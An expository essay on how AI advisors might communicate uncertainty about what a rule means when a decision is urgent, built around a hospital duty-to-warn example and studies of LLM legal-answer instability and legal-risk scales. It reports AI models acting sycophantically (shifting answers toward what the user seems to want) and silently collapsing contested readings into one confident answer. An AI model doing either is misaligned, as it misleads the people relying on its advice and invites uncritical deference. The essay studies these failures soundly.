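# How AI advisors should convey uncertainty about what a rule means when time is short

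## What makes advice about an unclear rule difficult when time is short

An AI advisor is an AI model that tells a person whether a rule permits, requires or forbids an action. The person still decides, and is usually held responsible for the result. Much of this work is easy because the rule is clear and the advisor only has to find it. A reading is a defensible interpretation of the rule as applied to the case at hand. Advising becomes hard when the rule has more than one reading, the person has minutes to decide, and both acting and holding back could do serious harm.

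An advisor asked about an unclear rule when time is short can answer flatly or hedge, using words such as "probably" to weaken a claim. It can also ask for a missing fact, pass the question to someone with more authority or knowledge (referral), or decline to answer (abstention). Its stated confidence should match how often claims made with that confidence prove right, a property researchers call calibration. But even a well-calibrated answer, such as "60 per cent likely to be lawful", may leave a tired person at two in the morning with no idea what to do.

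Little research addresses this situation as a whole. Most of the relevant work comes from law, medicine and general research on calibration, and applying it here takes some care.

### Who asks

The US Department of Defense runs a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, that is open to all its employees. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) reported in June that more than 1.6 million personnel had used the platform in its first six months. The office was then moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. By September, the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). These totals include all uses, such as drafting memos, so they don't show how many urgent questions people asked about rules.

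Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, describes a Reddit post from the platform's launch in December 2025. A user posed as a commander who had ordered a second missile against two survivors of a strike on a boat, and asked whether any of this broke department policy. The chatbot called the second order "unambiguously illegal". Another news outlet found a military source who had received a similar answer. The chatbot didn't hedge, and perhaps didn't need to, since the legal commentary Wilkins cites treats the law on this point as clear-cut. But a reader can't tell from the tone whether the chatbot would have been as blunt about a less clear-cut question. Most of the current and former personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop were struggling to decide how far to trust the platform, which some users were already using for tasks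 "down to the tactical level".

The Dutch Ministry of Defence has had its own chatbot, DefGPT, since November 2024. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *DefGPT* entry lists the ordinary office tasks of summarising, searching and drafting. Legal advice is so far only an expected use. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and partner institutions have set up LEGAID, a project on AI legal assistants in the military, because they expect that commanders could ask such systems for a legal assessment of a planned operation. They say that incomplete information and extreme time pressure shape how users understand and trust the answers.

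Axon, a police technology company, sells Policy Chat, which looks up passages in a department's manual and uses a language model to answer officers' questions in the field. These manuals run from hundreds of pages to more than two thousand in New York, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation. Researchers at Washington State University are building an app for domestic violence calls that includes rapid interpretation of statutes and case law. New Atlas' *AI legal agent designed to guide police during domestic violence calls* gave late 2026 as the date for a beta version.

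### A threat at night

The night manager of a US hospital might ask an AI advisor whether staff may warn someone a patient has threatened. The patient has told a nurse that he will hurt a person outside the hospital, whom he named, this coming weekend. He is about to leave, and once he does, nobody can be sure where he will go or whether he will wait for the weekend. The hospital's lawyer isn't answering the phone.

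The governing text is a paragraph of the federal health privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(j). (The rule belongs to the regulations under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act.) In the version on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as it stood on 13 August 2026, a hospital may disclose patient information if it believes in good faith that two conditions hold:

- the disclosure "is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety;
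- the recipient is reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, "including the target of the threat".

The disclosure must also be "consistent with applicable law and standards of ethical conduct". Under paragraph (j)(4), the hospital is presumed to have acted in good faith if its belief rests on actual knowledge or on "a credible representation by a person with apparent knowledge or authority".

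Parts of this are clear. The target is a permitted recipient, and guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adds the police and family members, depending on the circumstances. The federal text only permits a warning, and state law determines whether the hospital *must* give one. In a proposal to amend the privacy rule, HHS (2021) noted that some states impose no such duty and that the rest apply a variety of standards. An advisor that relied on the federal text alone could correctly say that the hospital may give a warning but fail to mention that state law might require one.

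The word "imminent" can be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only violence about to break out, within hours at most. The wider reading covers any threat close enough that waiting would lose the chance to prevent it. A threat of violence at the weekend is not imminent on the narrow reading but may well be on the wider one.

Both readings have some support. The 2021 proposal would have replaced "imminent", which is still in force, with "reasonably foreseeable", and HHS (2020), announcing the proposal, described the existing wording as the "stricter standard". If the change would have widened the permission, some foreseeable threats must not count as imminent, and a threat several days away is plausibly one of them. In support of the broader reading, the ACLU pointed out in its comment on the proposal that HHS had deliberately left "imminent" undefined to give providers leeway.

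### Why rules leave doubt

Better drafting would help with "imminent", but the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to think that no drafting removes the problem altogether. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which plainly forbids a car but may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" or nobody could communicate a rule at all, and that around the core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases" where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to. In the hospital, a patient who is setting off now with a knife to find his target is in the core of "imminent". A remark that he will get even one day falls outside the term, and a threat for the weekend falls in the penumbra.

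The American legal scholar Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, disputed Hart's view that a rule's words settle the clear cases. We readily exclude a car from a park that bans vehicles because it would defeat any purpose the ban could have, whether quiet or safety. Suppose some townspeople want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful whether the rule excludes it. Fuller also considered a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller would let the first man go, even though only he slept. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sums up Fuller's position as the claim that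 a rule's language, by itself, could never determine any legal outcome.

The dispute matters in practice because an AI advisor that looks for doubt only in vague words will notice the doubt about the bicycle but miss the doubt about the truck. Considering the rule's purpose doesn't reliably settle the doubt either. HHS wrote in 2021 that the permission to disclose was meant to fit with a "duty to warn" third parties, which favours the wider reading of "imminent". But the surrounding rule exists to protect privacy, and some people who wrote to the department warned that police access to health records can keep patients from seeking care.

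*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague terms, which have a single meaning with a blurred boundary. Hart's picture runs the two together. "Imminent" is arguably both: it could mean "soon" or "certain to happen unless someone steps in", and if it means "soon", nobody has fixed how soon. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and gives just one. The paper's argument is conceptual, illustrated with cases, and it gives no rate at which models do this. The paper also acknowledges that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful. This matters a great deal under a deadline, because the manager cannot both warn and not warn. The advisor does nothing wrong merely by picking a reading, but harm begins if the manager never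 learns that there was a choice.

### Four doubts behind one "I'm not sure"

If the advisor replies that it is not sure whether staff may give the warning, the manager can do very little with that answer, because the advisor could be unsure for any of four unrelated reasons. Each calls for a different next step.

The doubt may be about what the rule means, which is called interpretive uncertainty. Everyone agrees on what the patient said and when he means to act, but it is unclear whether that is soon enough to count as "imminent." A lawyer could reduce this uncertainty, but talking to the patient again could not.

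The facts may also be in doubt. It may be unclear whether the patient meant the threat, whether he knows where the other person lives, or whether the nurse heard "this weekend" or "some weekend." Legal skill can't resolve these doubts, but two minutes with the nurse might. Learning the facts can also remove the uncertainty about the rule. If it turns out that the patient plans to go straight to his target tonight, the threat is clearly "imminent" and the advisor no longer has to work out how far that word extends.

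People easily mistake doubt about enforcement for doubt about meaning. The Office for Civil Rights, part of HHS, enforces the privacy rule. According to HHS's *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, the office "would not second guess a health professional's good faith belief" that a patient poses such a threat. That is a strong reason not to fear a federal penalty, and such fear matters, since the 2021 proposal aimed to encourage disclosure without it. But the statement doesn't clarify what "imminent" means. It also covers only health professionals, while the person asking is a manager, and only one office's enforcement of one set of federal rules. The presumption in (j)(4) has a similar limit. A nurse who heard the threat is a person with apparent knowledge, but a chatbot's opinion is hard to fit under the plain words "a person".

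Last, the model may be unreliable. It could have absorbed the 2021 proposal in training and present "reasonably foreseeable" as current law, giving an easy but wrong yes to a hard question. It could also favour the answer the manager seems to want. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, on military AI, traces this tendency to the people who rate a model's outputs. They score answers higher when the answers match their own beliefs, so the model learns to conform. A manager who types "we can warn him, can't we?" has already shown which answer they hope for. Reading the regulation would correct either error, and it takes a few minutes if someone supplies the paragraph number.

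### What a deadline removes

A short deadline leaves the manager no time to have someone research the question, get a second opinion or go through the advisor's reasons, as the manager would if there were a day to decide.

CDAO credits GAMECHANGER with often cutting research time from months to hours. That helps a policy office a great deal, but hours are still too long for someone who has only twenty minutes.

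A second opinion can also be unavailable because of where the lawyer is. In *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026), Smith, a US Army lawyer, reports that brigade lawyers in training for large-scale combat are rarely in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fight, and often sit in the main post or further back. Calling them takes a radio transmission, which can give away a position. Smith's remedy is to teach officers enough law beforehand that they can decide alone. A former police commander quoted by the ACLU makes a similar argument, saying that patrol officers need about 35 policies and should know them without an AI. This is sensible, but it probably helps most with the core of a rule, and a well-trained officer will still be uncertain at its edge.

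Losing the chance to check the advisor's reasons may matter most, because the official safeguards depend on that check. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* makes the user accountable for anything derived from GenAI.mil. The Dutch register relies on a human to assess what DefGPT produces. The ACLU observes that Axon advertises "instant answers" but also warns officers to "always verify with the official policy source". The officers who most need an instant answer won't verify it, but the responsibility stays with them.

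### Deference and paralysis

Deference and paralysis are two things that can go wrong once the advice arrives. Deference is accepting advice without weighing it, including when it is wrong. It is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that language models might lead to deference because people tend to use another person's answer as material for their own thinking but take a model's confident, finished prose as *the* answer. Paralysis is harmful delay or inaction caused by doubt about what is allowed. Smith lists slow decisions in time-sensitive situations among the consequences of weak legal training, though this is a practitioner's judgement without measurements.

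Outward behaviour doesn't always show which of the two failures has occurred. If the manager warns nobody because the advisor stated flatly that a weekend threat is not imminent, the silence is deference. If the manager spends five minutes finding out exactly what the patient said, the delay is neither failure, provided it does no harm.

The obvious fix for each failure makes the other more likely. If the advisor removes the hedges, the manager acts quickly but has no sign that the meaning of "imminent" is open to dispute, and so no reason to question the answer. If the advisor notes that lawyers could disagree and recommends consulting one, the advice is accurate, but the manager still can't reach the lawyer and has no way to resolve the doubt. Doing nothing then becomes the easy course, because a wrongful disclosure is a recognized breach with a penalty, while silence can, at least until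 the weekend, pass for compliance.

The trade-off is not fixed. An advisor that states which of the four doubts applies, and what would settle it, might reduce both failures. A stock disclaimer under every answer could make both worse. A manager who takes it seriously may not act, while one who has learned to skip it on easy questions may also skip it when the rule is unclear.

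## How a model can detect that a rule has more than one reading

An advisor can warn the night manager that "imminent" is open to dispute only if it has noticed this itself. Asking the model how clear the rule is turns out to be a poor way to check. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 university speech policies, some vague and some precise, and had people apply them to 20 real campus controversies. A model's direct ratings of the policies' ambiguity correlated only weakly with how much those people disagreed. On a second set of policies, in which decisive wording could hide real disagreement, the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the right order.

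Simulated readers did better. The researchers had a model apply each policy to each controversy from a range of viewpoints, then counted the conflicting verdicts. The resulting ranking correlated with the human one at 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a moderate result from one subject area, but it suggests that an advisor should look for ambiguity by applying the rule to cases rather than by inspecting the text.

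### From candidate readings to a changed answer

Lawyers commonly reason in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion, as Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*. Detecting a second reading takes four steps, which fall between finding the rule and reaching the conclusion:

1. List the candidate readings.
2. Find the word or gap on which they part.
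3. Apply each reading to the facts.
4. See whether the practical answer changes.

Checking a rule for more than one reading depends on having the right text. Linna and Linna point out that an AI system must use the version of a law that was in force at the time and notice when a special law displaces a general one.

A model probably misses most doubts at the step of listing the readings. A search for vague words would miss Fuller's truck, so the model needs something else to prompt it to look for alternatives. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts 12 interpretive strategies from those that judges use. One that keeps narrowly to the text would keep the memorial truck out of the park, while another that reads broadly for the purpose would let it in.

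The list also needs a filter, because a model asked for alternative readings can produce them for any rule. Work by He and colleagues counts an interpretation as reasonable only if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and rests on coherent reasoning. Both readings of "imminent" meet these criteria, but a reading on which the weekend is imminent because the manager is worried does not.

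The next step is to find where the readings differ. In the hospital example, they differ over a single word. When the rule has a gap instead, Dong and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule permits the act and whether it prohibits it. Two answers of "no" indicate that the rule doesn't address the act. In their example, a classroom policy says students may not use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

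In the manager's case, the hospital may warn the target on the wider reading of "imminent" but not on the narrow one, so the advisor has to raise the doubt. If the patient were on his way to the target now, both readings would permit the warning, and a note about the meaning of "imminent" would only use up time. The same paragraph has another vague phrase, "reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat", which could matter if the manager wanted to tell the patient's employer. But the text names the target as a permitted recipient, so the advisor doesn't need to mention that phrase for this warning.

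A "practical answer" should cover more than yes or no. Two readings may both permit a warning but differ on whom the hospital may warn, or whether it must warn anyone.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 similar instructions for legal cases. The model frames the issue, finds candidate provisions, matches facts to each legal element, and removes the alternatives whose elements the facts don't establish. The last instruction suits a system that must give one result. An advisor looking for ambiguity should keep any alternative that passes a fair test, even if it is the weaker one.

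### Asking the same question many times

Most experiments measure something simpler than this procedure, namely whether a model's answer varies. In repeated sampling, someone puts the same question to the model many times and counts the answers. Suppose 14 of 20 runs answer that the hospital's warning is permitted and six that it isn't. Entropy turns this count into a single number for how divided the answers are. If p is the share of runs that answer "permitted", then

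H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the two terms are 0.36 and 0.52, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and 20 identical answers give zero. A 14-to-6 split is already close to the maximum, so the raw count is worth keeping alongside the entropy.

Twenty runs is also a small sample. Getting 14 "permitted" answers out of 20 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. With five runs, a model that gives the minority answer 30 per cent of the time would still give five identical answers about one time in six. An advisor can make the runs in parallel, so a larger sample takes more computation but little extra time.

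*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. The test used 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, so at least one competent reader had favoured each side. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, and changed the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models then answered each question 20 times, with identical wording and with temperature, the setting for randomness, at zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

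| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Answers matching the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. The answer to one question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and all three models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. So when a model's answers split, there are often sound arguments on both sides.

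Unanimous answers are much weaker evidence that a rule is clear. Judges had split on all 500 questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them, so checking for unstable answers would have missed almost nine in ten contested questions. Some judges may have dissented over something other than what a rule meant, so the miss rate for interpretive uncertainty alone could differ. The models were also mostly unstable on different questions. All three gave varying answers on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance.

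These models are now old. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 newer set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 15 split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. When the models were given only the facts and the legal issue, each gave its more common answer between 71 and 97 per cent of the time. For the large commercial models, the figure was 89 per cent or above. These figures are averages over runs, so they can't be compared directly with the share of unstable questions in the earlier test, but they show that newer models' answers still vary.

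### Why 14 of 20 is not a 70 per cent chance in court

If 14 of 20 runs come out "permitted", that result describes only the model's output, but a manager who hears it could easily take it as a 70 per cent chance that a court would agree.

Claude 3.5's results show that a model can answer consistently and still often disagree with the court. Its answers matched the court 52.9 per cent of the time over all runs. Even if every answer on its 53 unstable questions had been wrong, at most 59 per cent of the answers it repeated 20 times out of 20 could have matched the court. Nobody should expect high accuracy on cases that divided the judges, and condensing each case to five paragraphs may have made some of them favour one side. Still, a reader who took "20 out of 20" as near-certainty would have been badly misled.

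Adding more models may not help, because they can share an error. The three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers but with the court on only 46 to 54 per cent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have leaned one way, or that similar training on similar legal texts leads models to similar answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that most errors among 15 models were specific to particular models, which supports comparing several. But all 15 gave the wrong answer to a contested doctrinal question about when the criminal law begins to protect life. In the hospital, five models that had learned to treat the 2021 proposal as current law might all answer "permitted" because of that shared error.

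To turn "14 of 20" into a probability, someone would have to collect many questions on which the model split that way and check how often the majority answer was right. Without that check, the advisor can use the split as a sign of doubt but shouldn't report it as a probability.

### Changing the wording and the order

Asking a model the same question repeatedly in identical words can miss doubt that a small rephrasing would expose. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 scenarios about insurance cover to 15 models, each in nine wordings, such as "yes or no", "no or yes" and "do you disagree". The model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

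That figure may understate how well models interpret rules. Some of the wordings contain multiple negatives that also confuse people, and without the four most troublesome wordings the share of unanimous results rises to a third. Most of the models were also small or lightly trained. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues also report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was fairly robust to rewording but still matched human judgements poorly.

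Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked with the plain yes-or-no wording, so their apparent certainty did not depend on the insurance policies. GPT-4 could also be firm about an answer that few people shared. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of the people surveyed thought she was covered.

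The order of the arguments can also change a model's answer. Suttle and Lillis gave their models opposing arguments, then swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The result flipped in 11 to 58 per cent of trials across all models, and in 11 to 18 per cent for the large commercial ones. An advisor that compares the narrow and wide readings of "imminent" should therefore run the comparison in both orders.

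Testing a model's answer by arguing back can wrongly suggest that a rule has more than one reading. With its larger reasoning allowance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials when it saw the case afresh with an argument for the other side, but in 55 per cent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Using a fresh session for each reading avoids the problem.

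Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. An advisor could paraphrase the manager's question in the same way, but paraphrasing the legal text is riskier because a careless paraphrase may change its meaning.

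### Comparing a panel of models

A panel of models can reveal a kind of disagreement that a single model cannot. Dong and colleagues distinguish a reader who can't decide from readers who decide firmly but differently. If one model always takes the narrow reading of "imminent" and another always takes the wide one, 20 runs of either will show no doubt, and the disagreement will appear only when the two are compared.

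He et al. used a panel of five open models to test 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. The models judged whether chatbot replies in about 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on desiring only "humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of the conversations.

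In these figures, a single dissenting model counts as disagreement, so one weak model that misreads a rule can make the rule look ambiguous. Entropy helps because it scores a four-to-one split lower (0.72 bits) than a three-to-two split (0.97 bits). The rules are also broader than most law. "Imminent" is vague, but much less so than "humanity's benefit", so the percentages probably don't carry over to statutes or hospital policies.

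The researchers then tested 12 strategies for interpretive guidance on the five rules with the highest entropy. The panel judged 5,000 conversations without guidance and again under each strategy. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for "humanity's benefit".

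If every model on an advisor's panel is instructed to read narrowly, the models may well agree that a weekend threat isn't imminent, even though the law is just as unclear as before. Guidance is more useful for detecting ambiguity when it leads to different readings. He et al. did something close to this when they ran each model under both the narrow and the broad strategy and picked out the conversations where the verdicts conflicted, which are the cases where the choice of reading changes the answer.

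They also reduced disagreement by rewriting rules. In one case, they changed "must discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty to "must not promote or condone" it, and entropy across the 12 strategies fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers thought the meaning had not changed substantially, but a reply that never mentions torture arguably breaks the old rule and clearly satisfies the new one. The people who write a hospital's internal policy could use this method to find and fix unclear passages, but an advisor has to work with the rule as written.

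The choice of models for the panel matters too. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats an earlier judging experiment on newer models and finds that several respond to how sympathetic a party is, which the original model never did. The effect varied from model to model. The paper suggests that newer models could more easily notice such details because they could read the full case materials, while some older ones worked from summaries. A panel that sees only a summary of the patient's threat may likewise miss the detail that makes the second reading plausible.

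### Do models silently choose a reading?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate ambiguity collapse with a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. The word could cover changes made for appearance, the upkeep of natural features, or any alteration of the grounds. ChatGPT answered yes and gave an explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who chooses among those meanings has to give reasons that a higher court can review, whereas the chatbot's answer read like a report of fact. The researchers partly blame training that rewards a single confident answer and penalises hedging.

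They also criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement among models as noise. They think it reflects positions that reasonable people hold, and that agreement among all the models could be worse because nobody would see that there had been a choice. This objection is fair for a rule about "humanity's benefit" but weaker for a hospital rule, because staff and patients have good reason to want the same answer from one day to the next. Even then, an advisor can give the same preferred reading every time and also name the other one.

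The evidence supports the claim that models choose one reading. When the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, all five models in He and colleagues' study tended to follow the broad one without being told to, although most leaned narrow on a few rules. If the same habit extends to legal rules, which nobody has shown, an advisor would tend to tell the manager that the warning is permitted without mentioning that it had taken the wider reading. According to the instability studies, the choice can also change from one run to the next, so two managers with the same question might receive opposite answers, both stated confidently.

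It is harder to tell whether models choose *silently*, because most of the experiments required a single answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked which party should win, Purushothama and colleagues asked whether the policyholder was covered, and He and colleagues asked whether a reply complied. A model that would have mentioned both readings in conversation could not do so in its final answer. The models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested discussed the competing arguments at length before naming a winner, but the question had supplied those arguments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude increasingly offer several alternatives when a user asks for a rewrite, though offering two phrasings is easier than noticing two readings of a regulation. A fairer test would use open questions about rules whose two readings lead to different actions, and count how often the replies mention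 both readings.

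## How lawyers grade the strength of a legal position

An advisor that has found two readings of "imminent" still has to tell the night manager how strong each one is. Lawyers do this for clients, and some use a written scale. The UK government has one for advice to ministers, and US tax practice has another for positions on a tax return. Both are written for trained professionals with time to research the question, so they need some adjustment before an AI advisor could use them under a deadline.

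### Three separate assessments

The current UK scale is in the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026), dated 8 September. It is for lawyers who advise ministers and other government decision-makers on whether an action would be lawful. They have to assess three things and keep them distinct:

- the chance that a legal challenge would succeed, if someone brought one;
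- the chance that someone will bring one;
- the impact of a challenge.

Lawyers estimate the chance of success. They must ask what a court would decide, even if no court is likely to hear the matter. Policy officials may know better than lawyers who would want to sue. The impact of a lawsuit includes fines, a court order cancelling the decision and damage to the government's reputation. It also includes the cost and delay of defending the case, which the government bears even if it wins.

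The chance of success goes into one of four bands, each with its own wording for the minister.

| Band | Chance that a challenge succeeds | What the lawyer tells the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 30% | Strong legal arguments in support |
| Medium low | 30–50% | Good legal arguments in support |
| Medium high | 50–70% | Supporting arguments, but more likely to lose than to win |
| High | Over 70% | A tenable argument, but significantly more likely to lose |
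| Unlawful | No figure | No tenable argument |

The chance that someone brings a challenge has the same four percentage bands. Impact has the four labels without percentages.

The "unlawful" row depends on a test of professional conduct, not on the percentage scale. Lawyers may call an action unlawful only if no tenable argument supports it, and an argument is tenable if a government lawyer could put it to a court without breaching professional duties. The test sets no minimum chance of winning, so a position with a 90 per cent chance of losing can pass. In all four rows above "unlawful", the lawyer begins by telling the minister that the decision is "proper and constitutional".

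Even when lawyers find a tenable argument, if the legal risk is significant they should give "full merits" advice, which weighs the arguments on both sides, "wherever practicable". They should also suggest ways to reduce the risk. A lawyer who suspects that no tenable argument exists must consult senior colleagues before saying so. If anyone proposes to go ahead anyway, the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, must be told.

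Suppose an AI advisor used this scale in the hospital and judged that there was a 40% chance a court would reject the wider reading of "imminent". That puts the warning in the medium-low band. The chance that anyone would take action over it might be much smaller, since the federal regulator has said it would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. If the advisor merged the two figures into "low risk", the manager would not learn that the warning might well be unlawful.

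The scale's three assessments also cover only the legal risk of acting, a gap that matters more in a hospital than in a ministry. A minister hears the case for acting from policy officials, usually in the same document. The manager may have nobody but the advisor, so it would also have to mention the danger to the person under threat and grade the legal risk of staying silent, since state law may require a warning.

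### How the wording changed from 2015 to 2026

The percentage bands date from the Legal Quality Committee's *Guidance Note on Legal Risk* (2015), which government lawyers wrote for their own use. They had found that lawyers used the same words differently. A "high" chance of losing could mean 55 per cent to one lawyer and 90 per cent to another. The bands were meant to fix that. They have stayed the same since, although the words around them have changed with each new version.

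The least noticeable change was to the definition of legal risk. In 2015, legal risk meant the risk of court action or a penalty, so an unlawful act that nobody would challenge carried little legal risk. Since 2024, it has meant the risk that an act is unlawful.

Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, reissued the document in 2022 as the *Attorney General's Guidance on Legal Risk*. It kept the 2015 rule that lawyers should call an action unlawful only if they had no "respectable" argument for it. But lawyers were now to say first that there was a "sufficient legal basis" for the decision and then explain the risk, so that the risk did not become "a perceived 'block'".

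Richard Hermer, Attorney General in Keir Starmer's government, replaced "respectable" with "tenable" in the 2024 *Attorney General's Legal Risk Guidance*. The two words have nearly the same definition, and the main change was in what lawyers had to say about the weakest positions. Relying on a merely tenable argument became a "last resort", and lawyers had to tell ministers that they were significantly more likely to lose. Relying on such an argument might also be inappropriate where a policy significantly undermined fundamental rights, especially if no court was likely to review it.

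When Attorney General Ellie Reeves issued the 2026 version, she dropped the "last resort" language and the passage on fundamental rights. Lawyers must now tell ministers that a low risk of challenge is "an important factor" in the decision. A proposal's being unlikely to end up in court, which was a reason for extra care in 2024, can now count in favour of going ahead.

Lawyers' description of the 50–70 per cent band has changed since 2022, though the numbers have not. In 2022 they described it as "comparable legal arguments for and against". In 2024 they described the counterarguments as "stronger", and in 2026 they describe the government as "more likely to lose than to win". A minister who read only the words in 2022 could have thought the odds were even.

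### Too cautious or too permissive

Local Government Lawyer reported in 2022 that Braverman had complained that government lawyers were "too cautious in their advice" and had needlessly hampered ministers. The worry is that a minister who hears "risk" will drop a policy that was probably lawful. In *From the Rule of Law to the Rule of Lawyers*, Casey and Zhu (2024) raise a constitutional objection to Hermer's version. They argue that lawyers should tell ministers the odds and how to improve them, but that whether to rely on a weak argument is a political choice. A civil servant who presents "last resort" as legal advice takes that choice away from an elected official. They also point out that Hermer left "fundamental rights" undefined.

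The present government takes a similar view of who should decide. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers, told them to feel "empowered to accept higher levels of risk" where they think this is justified. On the same day, the chancellor, John Healey, said that legal risk was not the "be-all and end-all" of ministerial decisions, according to the Law Gazette.

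Hermer complained that the old wording hid a likely defeat. He told MPs that ministers had been told there was a "respectable legal argument" for a policy, but not what the phrase meant. The Law Gazette reported him as saying it meant that the policy was highly likely to be unlawful but that "you wouldn't be struck off" for arguing otherwise. Local Government Lawyer noted that a House of Lords committee had also warned that the test could be "a very low threshold for authorising legally uncertain action".

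The 2026 wording partly addresses that complaint by putting the likely loss into the sentence the minister reads. It doesn't address the objection in *New government, new legal risk guidance* (Jones, 2026). Jones, who ran the Government Legal Department when the 2015 version came out, points out that a minister could now properly go ahead with something 90 per cent likely to be unlawful if no court will ever consider it. He doubts the new text will change lawyers' daily work much, and thinks its real audience is ministers. Green, in *When should ministers avoid acting unlawfully?*, objects on principle, arguing that every act of government needs a lawful basis and that most of what governments do never reaches a court.

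Both sides have a point, because Braverman is worried about ministers who freeze at any mention of risk, and Hermer about ministers who hear "respectable" and stop asking questions. The first reaction is close to paralysis and the second to deference, and the same sentence could produce either, depending on who reads it. Neither side offers a count of how often each happens. None of the four versions includes a procedure for checking whether positions in the 30–50 per cent band really lose 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Such a check would be difficult, since a decision that nobody challenges never produces a result.

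### The US tax ladder

American tax advisers measure in the opposite direction, by the chance that the taxpayer's position would survive a challenge. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains the table's three lower levels, which determine whether a return preparer owes a penalty for an unreasonable position. The levels "should" and "will" come from the formal opinion letters that tax lawyers write for clients.

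| Level | Test | Chance of being upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Rests reasonably on at least one recognised authority | About 20%, by custom |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities have substantial weight compared with contrary ones | About 40%, by custom |
| More likely than not | The preparer concludes in good faith, after analysis, that the position would succeed on its merits | Over 50%, official |
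| Should | The adviser expects success but sees some real doubt | About 70–75%, by custom |
| Will | The adviser sees no serious doubt | About 90–95%, by custom |

Only "more likely than not" has an official number. The customary figures for the other grades are rough and differ between firms, so two advisers who write "should" may mean slightly different things. The UK bands were meant to solve this problem.

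Reasonable basis, the lowest US level, is stricter than its name suggests. Under the regulations, a position that is "merely arguable" doesn't meet it. The UK test of a tenable argument looks easier to pass, though the two systems define their terms so differently that nobody could match them exactly.

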